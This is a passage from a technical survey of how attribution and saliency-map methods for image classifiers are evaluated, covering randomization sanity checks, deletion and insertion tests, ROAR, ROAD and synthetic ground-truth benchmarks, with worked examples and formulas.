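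If one class starts with all its relevance on the first of two units and another class starts with all of it on the second, five layers later the relevance is split 57.2% to 42.8% between the two units for the first class and 57.0% to 43.0% for the second. The top layers then have little effect on the map beyond its overall scale. DeepLift avoids this because it lets positive and negative contributions mix, and it was the only method of this kind to pass the test. The simplest LRP rule passes too, but in ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient times input.

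### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

Because gradient times input and IG with a black baseline both multiply by the pixel's value, black pixels get zero however random the network is, and bright pixels tend to get large values. Here is an example with two black pixels and two white ones:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
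| Gradient, trained network | 4 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The absolute values of the last two rows have a rank correlation of 1, although the gradients have little in common. When the signs are kept, the correlation is 0. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied real images by random vectors. The image's structure dominated the product, especially for handwritten digits, which are mostly black.

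Whether IG fails therefore depends on how the tester treats the signs. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised this objection in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the work. They randomized a digit classifier layer by layer and printed the sum of the attributions under each IG map. By completeness, this sum approximates the difference between the logits for the input and the black baseline, so it changes whenever that difference does. Rescaling every map to the same range, as Adebayo and colleagues did, discards this information.

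Adebayo and colleagues reply that such properties do not affect how people perceive a map. This is a fair point about heatmaps, since an analyst who looks at an unsigned IG map of a digit could easily mistake a random network for a trained one. But the criticism applies to the display, because the signed values do change when the network is randomized.

### The outcome depends on the task

A trained and a random network may also produce similar maps because the correct maps are similar. In the standard digit dataset, each image contains one digit on an empty background, so a map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network also responds mainly to the digit. The label test has the same weakness, since even a network that memorizes shuffled labels has to use the digit's pixels to tell the images apart.

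Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, treat the task as a confounder, a factor that influences both the model and the images used in the test. They propose averaging over several tasks. If $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$ and $S(x; M')$ the map for a random network, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

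The original test uses only the natural task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld designed others in which a trained network should use different pixels from a random one:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether it was missing.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
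- **Image pairs.** They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of them determined the correct label. Accuracy was about 77%.

Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks on all three tasks. In the espresso example, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

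Their evidence consists of example maps for simple tasks, without similarity scores. It is also compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain visible. A network trained on shapes can learn different convolutional filters from one trained on digits, so its guided backpropagation map can differ even if the map hardly depends on the top layers. The method can therefore show what the lower layers respond to and still explain poorly why the network predicted one class over another.

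The test's result also depends on the network's architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the weight test on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They rated the changes in the maps by eye on 15 images, with a maximum score of 7. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN, while IG scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same networks. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation discards no negative signals there and works like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised the SSIM scores although it was unrelated to the photograph.

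### Randomizing the top layers leaves much of the model intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that an accurate map should often stay partly the same during cascading randomization. They split the network into trained lower layers $\phi$ and randomized upper layers $g$, so that the output is $g(\phi(x))$. If changing a pixel does not change $\phi(x)$, it does not change the output either, whatever $g$ is, so the pixel's attribution should be near zero both before and after the randomization.

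They tested this on VGG-16 by keeping the first 12 layers and randomizing the rest, with five random seeds. In the LRP maps, features such as a hat, the outline of a fish and a golf ball stood out both before and after randomization, while a lake's surface and a lawn remained unimportant. Uniform surfaces were already less relevant when they explained the layer 12 activations without the layers above.

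Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose that all units in a strong group are at least $K$ times as active as any unit in a weak group, and that both groups feed a unit with random, normally distributed weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution is at least as large is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}} \right)$$

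where $n$ is the number of units in each group. For $K = 5$ and groups of equal size, this is 6%. If the weak group has four times as many units, it is 12%. Regions with strong activations therefore usually continue to dominate the output, and with it the map, even though the output itself has changed. The theorem covers a single unit, and the VGG-16 maps suggest that something similar happens in whole networks.

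Some networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has them, and found that its 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so the model had not changed much. The LRP map also stayed largely the same. The part that came through the skip connection hardly changed, while the weaker part that came through the random layer changed a lot. A completely different map would have been wrong about this network.

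### Noise scores well

Even when the model does change, a low similarity score may come from noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in two maps, SSIM is a product, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero and this factor is close to zero as long as the variances are large compared with $c$. A method that ignored the model and drew a new random map each time would therefore pass with an almost perfect score. The near-zero scores of Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with random noise show the same thing.

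This favours the plain gradient, which is very noisy in deep ReLU networks. Binder and colleagues noticed the problem because another test reversed the order of the methods. When they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the drop in the network's output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient and IG. They accept that a map should depend on the model's weights, but they recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomization changes the map, not to rank methods that pass.

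### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduced Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), which changes the weight test in two ways. It averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomizes from the bottom layer upwards, so that trained lower layers cannot preserve the original signal. With these changes, the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

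Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps with each other. It measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of attributions in the $i$-th of $B$ value ranges. If the attributions are spread evenly over four ranges before randomization and over eight afterwards, the complexity rises from 1.39 to 2.08 and the score is 0.5. A map of pure noise is equally complex before and after randomization, so its score should be close to 0.

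The new measure changed the ranking considerably and put guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. It is not fully reliable either, since LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below random attributions in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests from 0 to 1 on whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. In all 16 combinations of network and method group, one of the revised tests did better than the original, but often by less than the variation between runs. The original test scored 0.52 to 0.69 and the revised ones 0.53 to 0.74. All ten attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat under randomization, so all passed if the test is treated as yes-or-no.

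Researchers still used both the old and new versions in 2025. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists the weight test as a measure of fidelity and describes variants that randomize the whole network, single layers, or layers in either order. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies Efficient MPRT to classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

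*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows why a single high correlation is hard to interpret. The method it tests explains how far apart a model places two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly. The researchers shuffled the weights of four layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time. Eleven of the twelve rank correlations were between −0.18 and 0.30, but shuffling one layer alone gave 0.92. This could mean the method misses the layer's role, or the layer matters little for this pair of pictures. Measuring how much the model's own output changed would help distinguish these explanations.

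### What a pass or a failure establishes

A method can pass a randomization test and still be wrong, because passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. For example, reversing the sign of every gradient makes evidence for a class appear as evidence against it, but leaves the rank correlation between the maps for the trained and random networks unchanged. The reversed gradient therefore passes whenever the original gradient does. DeepLift passed the test of Sixt and colleagues even though it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

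Failing a randomization test counts against a method only if the model's behaviour changed, the comparison kept the signs, and there was reason to expect the trained and random networks to use different pixels. The case against the $z^+$ rule is stronger than most because it does not rely on random weights. Sixt and colleagues left the network intact and compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the $z^+$ rule and similar methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods on the same images. Noise cannot explain such a high similarity, but it is expected from multiplying non-negative matrices.

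## Tests that remove features and watch the output

An attribution map can depend on a network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. To test whether the highlighted features affect the output, researchers remove features in order of attribution and record the output after each step. If the map is faithful, removing the top-ranked features should change the output most.

Removing a feature means overwriting it with a replacement value, such as black for a pixel. Many papers also call this value a baseline, but it is part of the test and can differ from the attribution method's own baseline. For example, IG can use a black baseline while the test that scores it replaces pixels with grey.

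### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two most popular versions. Deletion starts with the complete input and replaces its features one after another, beginning with the highest-ranked. Insertion starts with an input in which every feature has its replacement value and restores the features in the same order. The score is the area under the resulting curve of outputs. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ of $d$ steps, the area is

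$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

A good map has a low deletion area, because the output falls early, and a high insertion area, because the output recovers early.

Suppose a model recognises cats mainly by their ears, and either ear is enough:

$$f(x) = 0.6 \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3 + 0.1\,x_4$$

The features are the left ear, the right ear, the whiskers and the tail. Each is 1 in the input, and the replacement value is 0. Ranking A is left ear, right ear, whiskers, tail. Ranking B is left ear, whiskers, tail, right ear.

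| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ranking A | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Deletion, ranking B | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, ranking A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Insertion, ranking B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Ranking A scores better on deletion because it removes both ears first, and the output drops sharply only when both are gone. Ranking B scores better on insertion because restoring the second ear adds nothing to the output once the first is back. No ranking of these four features gets the best score on both tests.

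Deletion removes the most relevant features first. A tester can also remove the least relevant first, and with a good map the output then stays high for as long as possible. Insertion is this second test in reverse if both use the same replacement value, because restoring only the top two features gives the same image as removing all the others. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) derive the corresponding equation for the areas under the curves in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*.

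In practice, deletion and insertion usually use different replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with black and insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image. A classifier can mislabel an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon, whereas a blurred canvas creates fewer sharp edges. Blurring works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. With these settings, their method, RISE, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion for a ResNet50, ahead of Grad-CAM with 0.123 and 0.677.

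*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps scored better on deletion and more spread-out maps scored better on insertion. The paper favors deletion because it starts from the real image and so tests the model on inputs close to that image.

Both scores use only the order of the attributions. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every attribution leaves both scores unchanged, even though it would destroy completeness. Their alternative subtracts a penalty when a feature's share of the total attribution does not match its effect on the output. For a photograph of a warplane, the penalty lowered the insertion score from 0.992 to 0.809 for a variant of IG and from 0.975 to 0.908 for guided backpropagation, which reversed their order. Walker and colleagues consider the new order correct because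 the guided backpropagation map has less noise. The lower noise is weak evidence, since guided backpropagation also produces clean outlines for networks with random weights.

### Two reasons for the output to fall

The main flaw of these tests is that removing features creates out-of-distribution images. The output may fall because the image has lost information, or merely because it differs from the images the network was trained on.

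Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The images therefore still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

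Removing only a few pixels can also give misleading results. In an experiment with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that the output initially fell fastest when the pixels ranked highest by IG were removed, but the curve then flattened. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. IG's early lead may therefore partly reflect that it finds pixels whose removal disrupts the network even while the object is still visible.

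How unfamiliar an altered image is to a model also depends on the model's training. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two ResNet50s with the same architecture. The one trained with elaborate data augmentation still recognised heavily covered images with confidence, while the standard one did not, so comparing scores from these tests across models can mislead.

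### ROAR: retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered training set so that altered images are familiar to it. If the new network is much less accurate on the altered test set, the replaced pixels were informative.

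Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ImageNet and to datasets of birds and food. The gradient, IG and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring without averaging brought only a small gain. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the large gains, but they noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

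ROAR requires training many networks. The study covered 18 variants of the attribution methods and required 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained on each. ROAR also tests a different model from the one that the maps explain. If the original network recognises cats only by their ears, a correct map leads the tester to remove the ears. The new network can then learn to use the whiskers and stay accurate, so the correct map gets a poor score.

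ROAR measures which features contain information about the label, and these can differ from the features the model uses. Hooker and colleagues' own toy example has this problem. It has 16 features, of which only the first four contain information about the label. When they removed the other twelve first, a linear model lost accuracy quickly without retraining, but with retraining it lost none until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that retraining correctly exposes a bad ranking. However, all 16 features share a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the twelve uninformative ones to cancel it, so the original model did depend on them.

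### ROAD: hiding the shape of the mask

Retraining brings another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. If the map is good, the tester covers the object, but the new network can still answer correctly by looking at which side is covered. Its accuracy stays high, so the map appears to have failed.

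Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an altered image $x'$, a class $C$ and a mask $M$ that marks the removed pixels,

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information about the class in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information about the class in the mask's shape. The third term offsets the second only to the extent that the altered image hides the mask. If every removed pixel has the same grey, a network can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

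The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from IG and SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images.

The ROAD (RemOve And Debias) test fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the tester solves the equations for all of them together. The tester then adds a little noise so that a network cannot easily spot the filled pixels.

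When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed value, the rankings of eight attribution methods with the most relevant pixels removed first were unrelated to their rankings with the least relevant removed first (rank correlation −0.01). With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. IG with SmoothGrad had been the worst of four IG variants in the first order and the best in the second, but now it came first in both. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so ROAD skips the retraining. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

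However, the filling restores some of the information the test removed, since a pixel's neighbours often reveal its colour. It also assumes that neighbouring features are similar, which is reasonable for photographs but not for the columns of a table. Even a correlation of 0.61 leaves plenty of disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding relevant ones.

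ROAD was still in use in 2026, when Kim and colleagues applied it to their version of IG, which uses a coarse-to-fine path. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, their method scored best on one of three networks and about 0.001 to 0.003 worse than another method on the other two. Scores varied by up to 0.003 between random seeds, so gaps of this size are weak evidence that one method is better.

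### Both repairs favour blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR with two rankings that ignore the model. One removed random pixels, and the other removed a random rectangle of the same total area. On a dataset of bird photographs, the retrained network's accuracy was:

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
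| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neither ranking contains any information about the network, but under ROAR the rectangle counts as a far better explanation. This is because a missing block can remove the whole bird, while scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours. Methods that removed whole objects may have succeeded in Hooker and colleagues' study for the same reason.

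Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps slightly. The blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, so filling in pixels does not solve the problem. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the maps explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

Blurring cannot add information about the model to a map, but it could make a noisy map more useful by averaging out errors in single pixels. Better scores after blurring therefore do not prove that the tests are wrong. The rectangle is stronger evidence against the tests because it had no information about the model. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score.

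### The replacement value changes the ranking

Researchers who skip both repairs still have to choose a replacement value and a removal order. Blücher and colleagues show how much depends on these choices by ranking three methods, from best to worst, in four ways:

| Replacement | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from a random training image | IG, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, IG |
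| Content generated by a diffusion model | LRP, gradient, IG | IG, LRP, gradient |

IG comes first twice and last twice. Someone who wants to recommend it, or to recommend against it, can find a setting that agrees.

The broadest study of replacement values is *Back to the Baseline* by Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), which appeared online in December 2025. They tested over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacement values. The values resembled the baselines Myana and colleagues tried with ERIG: single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies.

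The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement value. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but that may not be a reason to trust it. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest known image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, compared with about 20% of the deletion score.

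Insertion starts from an image made only of replacement values, which is unlike a normal image whichever value the tester picks. Methods do well if they restore something recognisable in the fewest steps. The stable ranking therefore reflects how the network recovers from unusual images more than which pixels it uses in a normal one. On a vision transformer, with nine replacement values, the deletion rankings were as unstable as before, and the insertion rankings were less stable than on the ResNet50.

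Blücher and colleagues proposed combining the two removal orders in one score, the area for least relevant first minus the area for most relevant first. In the cat example, this gives 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 for ranking A and 0.05 for ranking B. The combined score ranked methods consistently across their 40 ways of removing features. Picard and colleagues tried ten replacement values on twelve methods and found the combined score as unstable as the other scores. They suspect that the earlier study lacked replacement values that remove information thoroughly.

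### Why this happens even in a linear model

Picard and colleagues trace the instability to a model simple enough for an exact solution. Let $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, let $u_i$ be the $i$-th feature that the tester removes, and let the deletion score be the sum of the outputs after each of the $d$ steps. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$ at that step and at all later ones. The first feature removed therefore counts $d$ times and the last one once:

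$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d - i + 1)\, w_{u_i} x_{u_i}$$

In a linear model, the score is lowest if the largest products $w_i x_i$ come first. Gradient times input, occlusion and IG with a zero baseline all give exactly $w_i x_i$, and RISE ranks the features in the same order, so all four get the lowest possible score.

Now let the tester add noise with an average of $\mu$ to each feature instead. On average, this changes the output by $\mu w_i$, and the expected score is

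$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d - i + 1)\, w_{u_i}$$

The feature values no longer affect which order is best. If the noise lowers the features on average, so that $\mu$ is negative, the features with the largest weights should come first. The plain gradient gives this ranking, and so does SmoothGrad, which equals the gradient in a linear model.

Picard and colleagues state this result for noise between 0 and 1, but the sign is wrong for that range. Such noise averages ½ and raises the output when the weights are positive. Because a lower score is better, the lowest weights should come first. If the noise averages zero, all rankings tie. The function $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 4)$ illustrates all the cases. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first because its weight is 3 and that of $x_2$ is 1, while IG ranks $x_2$ first because its weight times its input is 4, compared with 3 for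 $x_1$.

| Replacement | $x_1$ first (gradient) | $x_2$ first (IG) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Added noise, average −½ | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 | 6.5 + 5 = 11.5 |
| Added noise, average 0 | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| Added noise, average ½ | 7 + 1.5 + 9 = 17.5 | 7 + 0.5 + 9 = 16.5 |

Their main point still holds after the correction. The best method depends on the replacement value, even though the model is linear and its weights are known. The same is true for insertion.

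### A replacement value for each model

Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement value that removes information and keeps the image in distribution, but none of the usual values did both. Those that removed more information, as measured by the fall in the logits, also pushed the images further out of distribution. When they gave a ResNet50 images consisting only of a replacement value, it confidently predicted a class for most of these images.

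Replacing removed features with realistic generated content does not solve this. Suppose a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow as important, so the tester removes it, but an image generator uses the rest of the image to fill the gap with new snow. The model still recognises the husky, and the faithful map gets a bad score. Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should not depend on the image being tested.

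It should depend on the model, they argue, because what counts as empty varies with architecture and training. They compute an image for which all the inputs to the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's constants determine the logits. To keep the image reasonably natural, they fix the strength $r$ of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

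$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. The images for nine networks looked very different from one another. On the ResNet50, the new replacement removed more information than the usual ones at the same degree of strangeness.

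This improves the replacement image used in the test, but it does not establish that the resulting rankings are right. The optimization may miss the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Also, the network's response is near zero only for the complete image, while a deletion test pastes parts of it into a photograph, where they may not be neutral.

### What a good score establishes

For a single model, a low deletion score is direct causal evidence that overwriting these pixels with this value lowered the output faster than overwriting others did. It is safer to conclude that the model relies on these pixels in the original image if the result holds for several replacement values and both removal orders, and if the map scores better than random rectangles as well as random pixels. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. This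 is better than using one value, but an average can hide the fact that a method scores better than others with black and worse with blur, so the separate scores are worth reporting too.

Outscoring other methods is weaker evidence for a method when it makes the same assumptions as the test. In the linear model, replacing feature $i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the IG attribution with $r$ as its baseline. IG is therefore certain to get the best possible score with that baseline, but may not with a different one. This may be why the blurred baseline did well when Sturmfels and colleagues also blurred the removed pixels. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes a similar case for language models, where a method that measures the effect of zeroing features should in theory do best on a test that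 zeroes features and measures the change in probability.

Møller and colleagues train a network to produce maps with the best possible insertion score. The network learns to rank pixels so that the model's output changes little when only the top $k$ remain, for randomly drawn $k$. A single ranking can be ideal for every $k$ only if the best set of $k$ features is always part of the best set of $k + 1$. The function $x_1 x_2 + 0.5 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with zero as the replacement value, breaks this condition because the best single feature to keep is $x_3$, but the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$.

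Their maps scored higher on average than those of other methods on insertion and deletion, as expected from the training. The maps also did well on a measure of stability and passed the weight randomization test, which is more informative because the training did not optimize for either.

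## Tests on data and models with known answers

Removal tests need a replacement value, and the choice of value can change how attribution methods rank. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building the data or the model so that they know in advance which features matter. They then check whether an attribution identifies those features.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes between knowing which features determine the label in the data and knowing which features influence the model's output. A faithful attribution has to match the features that influence the output. These are the same as the features that determine the label only if the model has learned the intended cue, and a trained model may have learned something else.

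### BAM: the same images, two models

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM by pasting objects, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten objects appears in each of ten scenes 1,000 times, so the object gives no clue to the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Then they removed each cue to check that the networks used the intended one:

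| | Full image | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object model, accuracy | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene model, accuracy | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

A good attribution method should therefore give the object more credit in the object model than in the scene model. Let $G_c(f)$ be the average attribution of the pixels in region $c$, here the object, over images that model $f$ classifies correctly. Each map is first scaled to run from 0 to 1. The model contrast score is

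$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2)$$

where $f_1$ is the model for which the region matters more.

A test that checked only for low object attributions in the scene model would give a map of zeros a perfect score and favor methods whose maps are mostly dark. Suppose one method gives the object 0.70 in the object model and 0.30 in the scene model, while another gives 0.20 and 0.18. The second scores better on the scene model alone, but its contrast is only 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the first. The contrast cancels any constant that a method adds to both maps, but it still depends on the spread of the method's values, so halving them all would halve the score. Scaling the maps reduces this problem, although the scale then depends on each map's brightest pixels.

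Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the methods that produce heatmaps. Yang and Kim also trained ten scene models. In the first, a dog appeared in every image of one scene class, in the second it appeared in two classes, and so on up to all ten. When the dog was only in bamboo forests, removing it cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When it was in every class, removing it cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy. The other heatmaps changed much less, and guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges for all ten models.

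Another of Yang and Kim's tests adds a dog optimized to leave all the logits almost unchanged. For most methods, but not Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, the attribution in the dog's region changed by more than 10% in over 80% of images. They count this as an error, but the dog's pixels may contain evidence for and against a class that cancels out. A correct map could then fail the test, because Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions. The plain gradient did well on this test despite its low contrast between models.

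*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It takes a test accuracy of about 99% as evidence that the networks rely on the shapes, rather than removing the shapes to check. This accuracy makes reliance on the background unlikely, but a network might recognise a triangle by one corner. A map that highlighted only that corner would then be correct but still score badly against the outline of the whole triangle.

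### FunnyBirds: removing a beak or a tail

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains images of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because the images are rendered, a tester can remove a part and show the background behind it instead of covering the part with a grey patch. Half of the training images were missing a random number of parts, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution. For these images, every species that matched the remaining parts counted as a correct answer.

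For each test image, the tester removes one part at a time and records the drop in the logit. The attributions within each part are summed, and the score compares the two rankings of the parts:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.5 means no relation on average.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
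|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

IG's score of 0.59 on ResNet-50 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.18. IG was much better at telling classes apart. For this test, the researchers picked two other species that each shared two parts with the bird in the image, and checked whether the map for each species gave more weight to the parts that species shared with the bird. IG scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Taking absolute values lowered this to between 0.74 and 0.86, so the signs carried useful information.

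Low correlations do not prove that the maps are wrong, because the "true" importances treat each part separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, both appear unimportant, like the cat's two ears in the deletion example. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that a real model may not process parts separately, but they consider the simplification necessary because an attribution map also gives each feature its own number.

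### Grids of images and equal depth

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes grid tests, in which the tester joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and computes an attribution map for the logit of one class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

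Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of a network after its last convolutional layer, whereas IG explains the whole network. To compare them at equal depth, Rao and colleagues split the network in two, $f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$, and computed attributions for the output of the first part, $f_{\text{pre}}$. At the input pixels, IG's positive attributions were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, IG did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining less of the network.

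Heavy blurring also raised IG's pixel-level score on VGG19 above Grad-CAM's last-layer score. Blurring lets neighbouring positive and negative attributions cancel before the score discards the negative ones.

The correct attribution in an ordinary grid is uncertain because the cells can affect each other's logits. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, features of one can raise the logit for the other breed, so a map that highlights both may be correct. The stricter version, DiFull, processes each photograph separately and gives each cell its own classifier, so the other cells cannot affect the explained output. It includes two cells of the same class to detect methods that highlight anything resembling that class. Grad-CAM highlighted both cells because it averages gradients over the whole grid.

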